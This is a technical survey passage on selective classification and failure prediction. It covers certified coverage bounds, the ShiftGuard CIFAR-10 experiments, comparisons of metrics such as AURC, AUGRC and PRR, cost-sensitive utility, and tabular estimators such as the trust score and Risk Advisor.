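When the accepted calibration examples include no failures, the formula reduces to (1 − b)^m = δ. The number of accepted examples needed to certify a risk of b is then

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − b)

Certifying 5% risk at 95% confidence takes 59 accepted examples without a failure, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4. One failure raises the requirement to 93 examples, and two raise it to 124. Certifying 1% risk takes 299 examples without a failure. The top three of the ten predictions are all correct, but with only three examples, we can certify only that the risk is below 63%.

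Now suppose there are 315 candidate rules, and the overall confidence must still be 95%. Each rule gets δ = 0.05/315 ≈ 0.000159, and the number of examples without a failure required for 5% risk rises from 59 to 171. This number depends on the logarithm of δ, so 315 times as many rules only about triples it.

The choice of bound can matter more. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler upper bound on risk than Clopper–Pearson, but a much looser one when failures are rare. Zhou and Wang calculated how many accepted examples, all without a failure, each bound needs to certify 10% risk with 200 calibration examples, an overall δ of 0.1 and 200 candidate thresholds. The Clopper–Pearson bound needs 73, while Hoeffding's needs 380, which is more than the 200 available, so it could not certify even a perfect detector.

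Choosing the threshold on one labelled set and certifying only that threshold on another also avoids the correction. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which uses proof-checking software to judge mathematical answers, gives a guarantee for each approach. 59 examples are again enough to certify a single threshold. But the labels used to choose the threshold can't also count toward the certificate, and if that threshold fails, there is no other candidate to use instead.

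### ShiftGuard: five scores with few labels

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, used certified coverage to compare estimators. The classifier was one ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with a single random seed. It made 708 errors on the 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 92.9%. Gogulapati compared five scores on this frozen network:

- the MSP
- softmax entropy
- the distance from an image's features to the average features of correctly classified images in the predicted class
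- a logistic regression combining the MSP and entropy
- a logistic regression combining all three

A separate set of 1,000 images served to fit the two regressions and to fix 21 candidate thresholds for each score. Five scores, 21 thresholds and three sizes of calibration set make the 315 rules of the calculation above. For each score and calibration size, the procedure picked the rule that accepted the most calibration images among those with an upper bound within the limit. These are the shares of test images accepted at a 5% limit:

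| Score | AUROC | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | 0.822 | none certified | none certified | 62.0% |
| MSP + entropy | 0.924 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| All three | 0.881 | none certified | 67.7% | 80.6% |

Adding distance to the other two signals made the score worse, mostly among the predictions that looked safest. The 5,000 test images ranked safest included 8 errors with entropy, 34 with the three-signal score and 48 with distance alone. At 90% coverage, entropy and the three-signal score were almost level, with 281 and 286 errors. This is a problem when labels are few, because a certificate then depends on a long run of accepted images with hardly any failures.

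The contrast at 250 images is partly due to luck, though. Entropy certified the limit there because it accepted 178 calibration images without a failure, just above the required 171. Its error rate on the test set at that threshold was 0.65%. If that is close to the true rate, the chance of 178 images without a failure was only about 31%. The same calculation for the three-signal score, which had an error rate of 1.6% at 70% coverage, gives about 6%. Entropy had a better chance of certifying the limit, but it would probably have failed too with a different sample of 250 images.

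The risk limit, the upper bound and the observed error rate are three different numbers. For entropy at the 5% limit they were as follows:

| Calibration images | Accepted | Failures among them | Upper bound | Observed test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 178 | 0 | 4.80% | 0.65% |
| 500 | 401 | 4 | 4.22% | 1.30% |
| 1,000 | 846 | 15 | 4.03% | 2.05% |

The bounds are below 5% because there were only 21 thresholds to choose from, and the bound at the next one up exceeded 5%. The observed error rates are lower than the bounds because each bound has to allow for chance variation across 315 rules, which also reduces coverage. Another entropy threshold accepted 94% of the test images with a 4.45% error rate, so coverage at 5% risk, read directly off the test set, would be at least 94%. The certified coverage with 1,000 calibration images was 85%. A benchmark should not compare its certified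 coverage with coverage that another paper read off the test set, or the reverse.

Gogulapati also tried a 10% limit, but the network's overall error rate was already below that, so it did little to separate the scores.

The study is small. Resampling the test images put the AUROC of the three-signal score 0.035 to 0.049 below that of MSP and entropy combined. That range accounts for the choice of test images but not for randomness in training. The differences among the three confidence-based scores are too small to interpret. The three calibration sets are nested, so they are not independent repetitions. The distance score is deliberately simple, and a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance might do better. Despite the name, Gogulapati ran no experiments on shifted data.

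### When most predictions are wrong

CIFAR-10 is an easy case because nearly all predictions are correct. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, applied Geifman and El-Yaniv's method to a much harder problem, identifying molecules from their mass spectra. For each spectrum, a model ranks up to 256 candidate molecules. An ensemble of five transformer networks put the right molecule first for only 17% of the test spectra, and among the top 20 for 57%. The study calibrated thresholds on half of the test set, with δ = 0.001, and measured coverage on the other half:

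| Risk limit | Coverage, right molecule must be first | Coverage, right molecule must be in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none certified | 15.5% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 42.5% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 64.9% |
| 50% | 18.3% | 100.0% |

Every observed risk stayed below its limit. Jürgens and colleagues point out that low coverage on the stricter task doesn't mean the scores are poor. If 83% of predictions are wrong, even a perfect ranking could accept only about 22% of all predictions at a 20% risk limit.

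The guarantee may also be weaker than it looks, because the binomial bound assumes the test spectra are independent. The 17,556 spectra come from only 2,998 molecules, about six each, and a model that fails on one spectrum of a molecule is likely to fail on the others. If spectra of the same molecule ended up in both halves, results on the evaluation half would not reveal the problem.

### Choosing among many rules

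A system can easily meet a limit on risk alone by answering almost nothing. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, argue that operators also need a coverage floor, a minimum share of inputs that the system must answer. Their procedure either certifies both the risk limit and the floor or certifies nothing.

Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, consider an auditor testing a vendor's claim that at least one rule on a fixed menu accepts a share κ of inputs with an error rate of at most α. To refute the claim, the auditor has to show that every rule on the menu fails.

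Rejecting the claim requires no correction for the number of rules. If the claim is true, some rule works, and the auditor can wrongly reject the claim only if the test of that rule gives the wrong result. Certifying a rule does require a correction, because a misleadingly low bound on any candidate's risk could lead to the wrong choice.

A long menu still costs the auditor data. For rules that accept up to K separate intervals of the score, the number of labelled examples needed grows roughly as

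K (1 − κ) / (κ γ²)

where γ is the margin by which every rule misses the risk limit. The result holds up to logarithmic factors, for large menus and small margins. The cost arises because the rule that looks best on a sample usually owes part of its good showing to luck, and a longer menu gives luck more room. High coverage floors limit the damage, since the rules then differ only in the few inputs they withhold. In simulations with K = 4, the extra cost of the menu was 4.4 times smaller at a 90% floor than at a 50% floor.

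Applying the usual correction where it isn't needed can make a test much less likely to refute a false claim. In one test on CIFAR-10 outputs, with 500 labels, four intervals and a 90% floor, every rule missed the claimed risk by at least five points. The uncorrected test refuted the claim 92% of the time, while the corrected version, which divided δ among the rules, never did. But failing to refute a claim does not certify any rule, so a user who wants a guarantee for a chosen threshold still needs the correction or separate data.

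### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee of Geifman and El-Yaniv requires the calibration examples and future inputs to be drawn independently from the same distribution. It also applies only to the classifier and score that produced the calibration results, so a retrained network has to be certified again. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average risk over all accepted inputs. With a threshold certified at 5% risk, the error rate on accepted inputs from one class or one hospital can be much higher than 5% if it is low enough on the rest.

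Because of this averaging, the guarantee can also fail when the mix of inputs changes. Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of differing difficulty and certified thresholds at a 10% risk limit, allowing a 10% chance of exceeding it. When the calibration and test data both included all six groups, the risk at the Clopper–Pearson thresholds never exceeded the limit in 100 trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, it exceeded the limit in 27 trials. Setting a separate threshold for each calibration group and using the strictest one reduced this to one trial, but average coverage fell from 62% to 2%.

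## Single numbers for the whole risk-coverage curve

Coverage at fixed risk describes one point on the risk-coverage curve, so somebody has to choose a risk limit first. Researchers who compare estimators without a particular user in mind usually reduce the whole curve to one number. The most common is AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all coverages:

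AURC = (1/n) Σ_{k=1}^{n} (failures among the k most confident predictions) / k

The ten selective risks computed above average 0.153, and lower is better. This means the expected error rate among accepted predictions is 15.3% at a coverage picked at random from the ten.

Software packages don't all compute the area the same way. Jaeger and colleagues join the points of the curve with straight lines (the trapezoid rule), which gives 0.138 here. The gap between methods shrinks as the test set grows, but on a small test set it can exceed the difference between two estimators. The usual way to handle tied scores is to average over all possible orders of the tied predictions. Under this rule, a classifier that gives every prediction the same score has an AURC equal to its error rate.

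### Distance from a perfect ordering

A perfect ordering places every correct prediction above every failure. Its selective risk is zero until coverage c reaches the accuracy (acc), and from there it rises as 1 − acc/c, because only failures are left to accept. On a large test set, the area under this curve is

AURC\* = (1 − acc) + acc × ln(acc)

With ten predictions it is better to add up the risks directly. Failures at ranks 8, 9 and 10 give risks of 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10 at the last three coverages, so AURC\* is 0.065. Excess AURC is the distance from this ideal:

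excess AURC = AURC − AURC\* = 0.153 − 0.065 = 0.088

The subtraction matters because an AURC is hard to interpret without the classifier's error rate. Cattelan and Silva point out that a perfect estimator on one classifier and a random estimator on another can both have an AURC of 0.05. By the formula above, this happens when the first classifier is wrong 30% of the time and the second is wrong 5% of the time.

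Excess AURC still depends on accuracy. Galil and colleagues show this with two classifiers that give every prediction the same score, so neither can rank its predictions. The classifier with 20% accuracy has an excess AURC of 0.32, while the one with 80% accuracy has an excess AURC of 0.18.

Cattelan and Silva therefore divide the excess by the excess of a random ranking, whose AURC is on average the error rate:

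normalised AURC = (AURC − AURC\*) / (error rate − AURC\*)

Normalised AURC is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one, whatever the classifier's accuracy. For the ten predictions, it is 0.088 / 0.235 = 0.38. Cattelan and Silva prefer it to AUROC because an estimator tuned for the best AUROC may not have the best AURC, whereas normalised AURC and AURC always rank estimators in the same order for a fixed classifier.

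They call normalised AURC insensitive to accuracy, but this is true only at the two ends of the scale. Replacing each of the three failures in the example with ten that have almost the same score lowers accuracy and leaves the AUROC at 0.76, but normalised AURC rises from 0.38 to 0.44.

### AUGRC: accepted failures as a share of all inputs

Selective risk is the number of accepted failures divided by the number of accepted predictions. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) defines generalized risk as the number of accepted failures divided by the number of all predictions, which equals selective risk times coverage. For the ten predictions, generalized risk is 0 up to rank 3, 0.1 from rank 4 to rank 7, 0.2 at ranks 8 and 9, and 0.3 at rank 10. Unlike selective risk, it never falls as coverage rises.

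The area under this curve is the AUGRC. The trapezoid rule, starting from zero risk at zero coverage, gives 0.095. If someone picked the coverage at random, an average of 9.5% of all inputs would be accepted failures.

AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC. To see why, note that picking a coverage at random is the same as setting the threshold at the score of a randomly drawn prediction. AUGRC is therefore the chance that, of two predictions drawn at random, the first is a failure and ranks above the second. This can happen in two ways:

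- Both are failures, which has probability (1 − acc)², and the first ranks higher, which happens half the time.
- The first is a failure and the second is correct, which has probability acc × (1 − acc), and the failure ranks higher, which has probability 1 − AUROC.

Adding the two gives the identity of Traub and colleagues:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

(Their verbal explanation leaves out a factor of one half.) For the ten predictions, the first term is 5/21 × 0.21 = 0.05 and the second is 0.045, so they add up to 0.095, as before. The second term is the AUGRC of a perfect ordering, so no estimator can reduce it without changing the classifier.

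The identity also implies that, at 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90, one extra point of accuracy lowers AUGRC about as much as three extra points of AUROC. This tradeoff between accuracy and ranking follows from giving every coverage equal weight, not from the needs of a particular application.

### The prediction rejection ratio is AUROC on another scale

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) starts from a system that hands its least confident cases to a perfect fallback, such as an expert who is always right. As the system hands over more cases, its overall error rate falls. PRR measures how much of the possible improvement over random rejection the estimator achieves:

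PRR = (area for random rejection − area for the estimator) / (area for random rejection − area for perfect rejection)

Since the fallback makes no errors, the only errors left are the accepted failures, and the denominator is still all inputs. The curve is therefore the generalized risk curve plotted from right to left, and the three areas are AUGRCs. Random scores have an AUROC of ½, so the identity gives them an AUGRC of ½(1 − acc). Subtracting the estimator's AUGRC from this leaves

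½(1 − acc) − AUGRC = acc × (1 − acc) × (AUROC − ½)

A perfect ordering has an AUROC of 1, so the denominator of PRR is ½ × acc × (1 − acc). Dividing one by the other cancels the accuracy:

PRR = 2 × AUROC − 1

For the ten predictions, PRR is 0.52 whether we calculate it from the areas, as (0.15 − 0.095) / (0.15 − 0.045), or from the AUROC, as 2 × 0.76 − 1. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma is also 0.52. When each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, AUROC and PRR measure the same thing on different scales, so agreement between them is not extra evidence.

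The equality depends on the fallback. If rejected cases drop out of the calculation, the curve shows selective risk instead, and the same ratio becomes 1 minus normalised AURC, or 0.62 for the ten predictions. The equality also fails for errors that vary in size, such as the distance between a predicted number and the true one.

A score built on the same curve can rank a less accurate classifier above a perfect one. Traub and colleagues examine F1-AUC, a higher-is-better score that combines coverage with the accuracy of the accepted predictions. When confidence orders the predictions perfectly, F1-AUC peaks at a classifier accuracy of about 56% and falls as accuracy rises further. By their formula, a classifier with 56% accuracy gets 0.71, while one that is never wrong gets 0.61.

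### Should one number include accuracy?

Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC because it measures accuracy and ranking together. They derive it by modifying the area under the precision-recall curve. AUPR-Success averages precision only at the correct predictions, so it is perfect whenever every correct prediction ranks above every failure, however many failures there are. AURC averages risk at every prediction, so failures count even when the ranking is perfect. They object to using excess AURC as the main metric because it is meant to remove the effect of accuracy.

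The CIFAR-10 network altered by Ding and colleagues shows why AURC is useful alongside AUROC. The version with 300 extra errors had the highest AUROC but the worst AURC, 0.61% against 0.44% for the original.

Galil and colleagues illustrate their objection with their two stock-market models. Model A is accurate but gives every prediction the same score, while model B is usually wrong but ranks its predictions perfectly.

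| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| AURC | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Excess AURC | 0.049 | 0 |
| Normalised AURC | 1 | 0 |
| AUGRC | 0.025 | 0.18 |
| PRR | 0 | 1 |
| Coverage at 1% risk | 0% | 40% |

(Galil and colleagues print an AURC of 0.12 for model B, but the formula for a perfect ordering gives 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = 0.23.)

An investor who can't tolerate an error rate above 1% can use model B for 40% of stocks but can't use model A at all. Yet model A's AURC is nearly five times better than model B's, and its AUGRC is seven times better.

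AURC can still be right about these models, because the better choice depends on how much an error costs. Suppose a correct decision earns 1, a wrong one loses L and a withheld one earns nothing. Model A then earns 0.95 − 0.05L per stock, and model B earns 0.40. Model A is better as long as an error loses less than 11 times what a correct decision earns. The example shows only that AURC can't replace a strict risk limit, not that it fails to measure uncertainty.

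Real classifiers can also differ in this way. EfficientNet-V2-XL has higher accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer that Galil and colleagues also tested on ImageNet. But no MSP threshold gives EfficientNet-V2-XL more than 95% accuracy on the images it accepts, whereas ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% at every coverage below 50%. Galil and colleagues conclude that the metric has to suit the task. They use AUROC and coverage at fixed risk to compare hundreds of models with very different accuracies.

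### How much should a confident error count?

Traub and colleagues, including three of the four researchers who wrote *A Call to Reflect*, later turned against AURC for a different reason, arguing that a few confident errors can dominate it.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how much weight each failure has in AURC. Let G be the share of predictions with a confidence score no higher than that of a given failure. The system accepts this failure at every coverage above 1 − G. At coverage c, the failure's contribution to selective risk is proportional to 1/c, which is large when few predictions are accepted. Adding up these contributions gives the failure a weight of −ln(1 − G) in AURC. In AUGRC, the failure contributes the same amount at every coverage where it is accepted, so its weight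 is G.

| Share of predictions no more confident (G) | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in AURC | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| Weight in AUGRC | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

AURC and AUGRC give nearly the same weight to unconfident failures, but AURC gives much more weight to the most confident ones. For example, the original network of Ding and colleagues has an AURC of 0.0044 on 10,000 test images. If its most confident prediction were wrong, AURC would rise by about 0.001, or more than a fifth. AUGRC, which is about 0.0039 by the identity, would rise by 0.0001, or less than 3%.

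As a result, AURC can improve while AUROC gets worse. Traub and colleagues demonstrate this with rankings of 20 predictions, but ten are enough:

| Ranks of the three failures | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 10 | 0.76 | 0.153 | 0.095 |
| 6, 7, 9 | 0.76 | 0.134 | 0.095 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 0.71 | 0.146 | 0.105 |

The last row's ranking has a lower AUROC than the first row's but a better AURC, because its top five predictions include no failure. Traub and colleagues consider this a flaw in AURC. They require a metric to improve whenever accuracy or ranking quality improves and the other stays the same, and they measure ranking quality by AUROC.

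AUGRC meets that requirement automatically because it is a function of accuracy and AUROC. But a user might reasonably reject AUROC as the standard. At 40% and 50% coverage, the ranking in the last row has no errors, while the original ranking has error rates of 25% and 20%. From 70% to 90% coverage, the original is better. AURC is also consistent in that moving a failure below a correct prediction always improves it.

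Traub and colleagues give a more worrying example from CIFAR-10. They compared a score from DeepGamblers, a method that trains the classifier to output a measure of its uncertainty, with the entropy of Monte Carlo dropout. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC, but a worse AURC. Its classifier made 446 errors, and a few confident ones were mostly responsible for the worse AURC. For both methods, the images with the most confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. If the label is wrong, the "failure" may be a correct prediction, and AURC gives the labelling mistake more weight than almost any real error.

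Traub and colleagues then re-ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, the DeepGamblers score moved from eighth place to third, even when both metrics were computed on the same trained networks. The MSP never moved by more than three places on the six ordinary test sets. The rankings were mostly stable when the test images were resampled 500 times, so sampling noise doesn't explain the changes. Resampling can't rule out label noise, though, because the same mislabelled images recur across the resamples.

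Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, considered AUGRC for their benchmark of malware detectors but kept excess AURC as the main ranking metric because they wanted confident errors to count heavily. In malware detection, a confident error is a wrong verdict that no analyst will review, and AUGRC gives less weight to the low coverages where such errors matter most. The two metrics ranked the methods similarly (a rank correlation of 0.91), so the choice made little difference to the overall results.

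Both sides have a case, because selective and generalized risk measure different things. Traub and colleagues acknowledge that selective risk is the right figure for a patient whose diagnosis the system has accepted. A hospital that wants to know how many of all its patients will get an unnoticed wrong diagnosis needs generalized risk. Averaging over coverages doesn't settle which matters more. Anyone who reports AURC should at least check the labels of the ten or twenty most confident failures.

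### Estimating AURC from a limited test set

The weights above describe an unlimited population. In a test set of n predictions, the usual AURC gives a failure at rank k (counting from the most confident) a weight of

1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n

and then divides the sum of the weights by n. In the example, the failures at ranks 4, 8 and 10 have weights of 1.10, 0.34 and 0.10, which add up to 1.53 and give 0.153 again. The failure at rank 4 accounts for more than 70% of the total.

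Zhou and colleagues also derive these weights by treating the unknown population position of each prediction as random, given its rank in the sample, and averaging −ln(1 − G) over the possible positions. Averaging the position before taking the logarithm gives the weight −ln(k / (n + 1)) instead. These weights are always slightly lower and give 0.143 for the ten predictions.

Both estimators are biased, but they approach the population value as the test set grows. Part of the bias comes from the weights. The largest possible weight is 2.9 with ten predictions and 9.8 with 10,000, while the population weight has no upper limit. The least confident failure has a weight of 1/n, while its population weight is close to zero. For a perfect ordering with 30% errors, the usual AURC is 0.065 with ten predictions, 0.052 with a hundred and 0.050 in the limit. The bias therefore matters little for test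 sets of thousands of images, but it does matter for a rare disease with a few dozen cases.

Computing either estimator takes little more than sorting the scores. Earlier researchers trained uncertainty scores on SELE, a looser lower bound of AURC, because they thought it was easier to optimize. Zhou and colleagues show that this substitute is unnecessary and fine-tune classifiers on AURC directly.

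### Errors with unequal costs

So far, every failure has counted as one error. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that AURC and excess AURC can't reflect differences in cost between failures. AURC is a weighted sum of failure labels, and the weights depend only on rank. If two failures with different costs swap places, the sequence of labels stays the same, so AURC does too. The same holds for any metric calculated only from the ranked sequence of right and wrong answers, including AUROC, PRR and AUGRC with right-or-wrong errors.

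Suppose one of the three failures in the example is a missed cancer that is 20 times as harmful as either of the others. Every metric so far has the same value whether the missed cancer is at rank 4 or rank 10. But the system accepts it at most coverage levels if it is at rank 4, and only at full coverage if it is at rank 10.

Traub and colleagues designed generalized risk to work with any measure of error, so costs can replace the zeros and ones. In the example, the area is then 1.33 when the missed cancer is at rank 4 and 0.19 when it is at rank 10. With costs, the identity with AUROC no longer holds, and someone has to supply the costs.

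Weighting the errors in AURC by cost has limited benefit because it ignores the value of correct answers. Lei and colleagues compare an answer that has a 10% chance of being right and costs 0.1 if wrong with one that has a 90% chance and costs 1. The expected costs are 0.09 and 0.10, so the best ranking under cost-weighted AURC puts the first answer ahead, even though it is probably wrong. If a right answer is worth 1, the expected values are 0.01 and 0.80, so the second answer should rank first.

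Their alternative extends Chow's rule to costs that vary by case. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L and an unnecessary refusal loses C, the system should answer when the probability of being right is at least

(L − C) / (1 + L)

If refusing carries no penalty, a model should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 50% if an error loses as much as a right answer gains, and at least about 95% if an error loses 20 times as much. When all errors carry the same penalty, ranking by the probability of being right is best for both AURC and expected value, so a benchmark with equal penalties doesn't need to account for these different thresholds.

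The experiments in *UtilityBench* are weaker evidence than the proof. Lei and colleagues tested 20 language models on 15,000 questions and found that models with nearly equal accuracy on answerable questions could differ clearly in utility. But the correct response to half of the questions was a refusal, so differences in willingness to refuse may explain much of the gap. Language models also judged the severity of the consequences, and six of the seven judges were among the 20 models tested. The judges' combined ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with that of human judges.

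### Which metric answers which question

On a frozen classifier there are only two orderings to choose between. AURC, excess AURC and normalised AURC always rank the estimators identically, because they differ only by constants that depend on the classifier. AUROC, PRR and AUGRC also rank them identically, for the same reason. Reporting one metric from each group is enough. When the classifiers differ, the metrics within each group can disagree, and the question decides which one to use:

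| Question | Metric | Ten predictions |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a correct prediction rank above a failure? | AUROC, or PRR on another scale | 0.76, or 0.52 |
| How far is the risk-coverage curve from the best this classifier could have? | Excess AURC | 0.088 |
| How large is that distance compared with random scores? | Normalised AURC | 0.38 |
| What is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over coverages? | AURC | 0.153 |
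| What share of all inputs become accepted failures, averaged over coverages? | AUGRC | 0.095 |
| How much can the system accept within a stated risk limit? | Coverage at fixed risk | 30% at a 10% limit |
| What do the accepted failures cost? | Generalized risk with costs in place of errors | Depends on the costs |

If an older paper doesn't report AUGRC or PRR, readers can calculate both from its accuracy and AUROC. They can't calculate AURC this way, because it depends on where in the ranking the failures are.

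## Tabular datasets and classical model families

A tabular dataset has one row for each case and one column for each feature, such as a person's age, education or working hours. Logistic regression, random forests, support vector machines and small neural networks can all learn from the same rows, so researchers can keep the data and the estimator fixed and change only the kind of classifier. Classical models rarely do well on raw pixels, so image benchmarks mostly compare neural networks with each other.

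An estimator that works on every model family can't depend on the classifier's inner workings. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, works only on neural networks. The trust score and Risk Advisor, the two main estimators in this section, need only the training data and the classifier's predicted labels.

The usual baseline is the classifier's own confidence, which each family calculates differently:

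- Logistic regression adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. With two classes, ranking by MSP is the same as ranking by distance from the decision boundary.
- A random forest averages the class probabilities of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the rows.
- A support vector machine (SVM) places its boundary so that the gap between the classes is as wide as possible. It returns a distance from that boundary, which a fitted S-shaped curve (Platt scaling) converts into a probability.
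- A small neural network uses the softmax function.

A single decision tree estimates probability from the class proportions among the training rows in the leaf a case reaches, and the leaves of a fully grown tree contain only one class. *Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that a single tree had an average MSP of 0.98 across 36 datasets. Because the score is almost always close to 1, it is of little use for ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong.

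The model families also misclassify different rows, so an estimator's AUROC on a forest is not strictly comparable to its AUROC on a logistic regression, even on the same dataset.

### The recurring datasets

Most of the tables come from the UCI repository, a public collection run by the University of California, Irvine. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Dataset | Size | What the classifier predicts | Likely reasons for failures |
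|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income (or Adult) | 48,842 people | Whether income exceeds $50,000 | Similar people with different incomes; groups with few training rows |
| Law School | About 28,000 students | Whether a candidate passes the bar exam | Groups with few training rows |
| Heart Disease | 303 patients from Cleveland, plus patients from other places | Whether the patient has heart disease | Little training data; unfamiliar patients |
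| Wine Quality | 4,898 white wines and 1,599 red | Whether the quality score is at least 6 | Training on white wine, testing on red |
| Card Default | 30,000 customers | Whether a customer defaults | Similar customers with different outcomes |
| Letter Recognition | 20,000 printed letters | Which of 26 letters it is | Boundaries too complicated for a simple classifier |
| Landsat | 6,435 patches of land | Which of six types of land it is | Similar readings from different types of land |

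*Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) uses Census Income, Law School, Heart Disease and Wine Quality. It tests the first two both with and without distribution shift, and the other two only with shift. In the shifted version of Census Income, the training data contains only men and the test data contains both men and women. In the shifted version of Law School, the training data contains only white students and the test data contains white and Black students.

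The cause of a failure affects which estimators can detect it. Two people with the same age, education and job can have different incomes, so a classifier given only those features must be wrong about one of them. An estimator can at best give both predictions low confidence. A logistic regression may instead confuse two letters because it can only draw straight boundaries. The features are still enough to tell the letters apart, so another model given the same row may detect the error.

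### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed an estimator that checks a prediction against nearby training rows. It works as follows:

1. Within each class, discard a share α of the training rows, choosing those in the sparsest regions, since they may be outliers. What remains is the set H_c for class c.
2. For a new row x with predicted class ŷ, find the distance to the nearest remaining row of class ŷ.
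3. Find the distance to the nearest remaining row of any other class.
4. Divide the distance from step 3 by the distance from step 2.

trust(x) = min_{c ≠ ŷ} d(x, H_c) / d(x, H_ŷ)

Suppose a classifier labels a wine "good", the nearest good wine in the training data is at a distance of 2, and the nearest bad one is at a distance of 1. The trust score is 1/2, or 0.5. A nearest-neighbour classifier would have called the wine bad, and any score below 1 indicates this kind of disagreement. If the distances were swapped, the score would be 2.

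The results depend heavily on the choice of distance. If one column holds income in dollars and another holds age in years, income dominates the distance unless someone rescales the columns. Lahoti and colleagues also point out that the method can degrade with many features.

Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score on five UCI datasets with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. They accepted the highest-scoring predictions and plotted the share that were correct (1 minus the selective risk). They also flagged the lowest-scoring ones and plotted the share that were wrong. Averaged over repeated random splits, the trust score did better than the classifier's own confidence across the datasets and model families. It also beat a similar ratio of distances that ignored the classifier's prediction, so the gain did not come from distances alone.

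"To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier" proves that, with enough data and well-behaved classes, a high trust score means the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low one means it disagrees. As Jiang et al. acknowledge, this doesn't guarantee that the score can predict errors, because the best possible classifier also makes mistakes where the classes overlap. The trust score should therefore help most when a classifier makes avoidable mistakes. This fits one of their experiments, in which the trust score's advantage over a neural network's own confidence shrank as the network trained longer on a table of handwritten digits and became more accurate.

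Later results are much more mixed. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, compared the trust score with the MSP on three tables and three families. They also tested their own method, NeighborAgg, which feeds two kinds of information into a small neural network: the classifier's probabilities and the row's similarity to its nearest neighbours in every class. These are the AUROCs, averaged over five runs:

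| Dataset | Classifier | MSP | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter Recognition | Logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Letter Recognition | Random forest | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Letter Recognition | Neural network | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Landsat | Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Landsat | Random forest | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Landsat | Neural network | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
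| Card Default | Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Card Default | Random forest | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Card Default | Neural network | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The trust score beats the MSP in only three of the nine rows. Two of these use logistic regression on tables with several fairly distinct classes, where a nearest-neighbour check can catch avoidable mistakes. The trust score never beats the MSP of a random forest. On Card Default, it is worse than the MSP for every model family, by 0.03 to 0.09. Customers who default probably look much like those who don't, so the nearest customer's label provides little information.

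NeighborAgg improves on the MSP in every row, but by less than 0.01 on Card Default with the forest and the neural network. It has an advantage over the other two scores because its network learns from a separate set of labelled validation examples.

NeighborAgg's most impressive result is 0.99, for logistic regression on Letter Recognition. However, NeighborAgg calculates a probability for every class, so it is itself a classifier. If it can identify nearly all of the logistic regression's mistakes, its own answers may well be better. A user who is free to change classifiers might gain more by replacing a weak one than by adding an estimator to it. Xiong and colleagues don't test this alternative.

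Tabular datasets also provide a useful test of temperature scaling. On Letter Recognition, it raised the neural network's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.938, a large gain for a method with a single parameter. Changing the temperature can reorder the predictions there because the dataset has 26 classes. It can't reorder them on Card Default, which has only two classes, so the small differences that Xiong and colleagues report on that dataset (up to 0.005) must have some other cause.

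### Risk Advisor

Lahoti and colleagues designed Risk Advisor to learn a classifier's mistakes directly. They run the trained classifier on its own training data and label each row by whether the classifier got it wrong. Then they train a second model, the meta-learner, to predict that label from the row's features.

The meta-learner is an ensemble of ten gradient-boosted tree models. Each model is a long series of small decision trees, in which every new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. The ten models use different random seeds and random samples of rows, so they disagree most where the training data does little to constrain their predictions.

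Let P be the average of the ten predicted probabilities that the classifier is wrong. The risk score is

risk(x) = P + H(P)

where H(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) is the entropy of P, which is 0 when P is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1 when P is ½. Like softmax entropy, the risk score needs a minus sign to serve as a confidence score.

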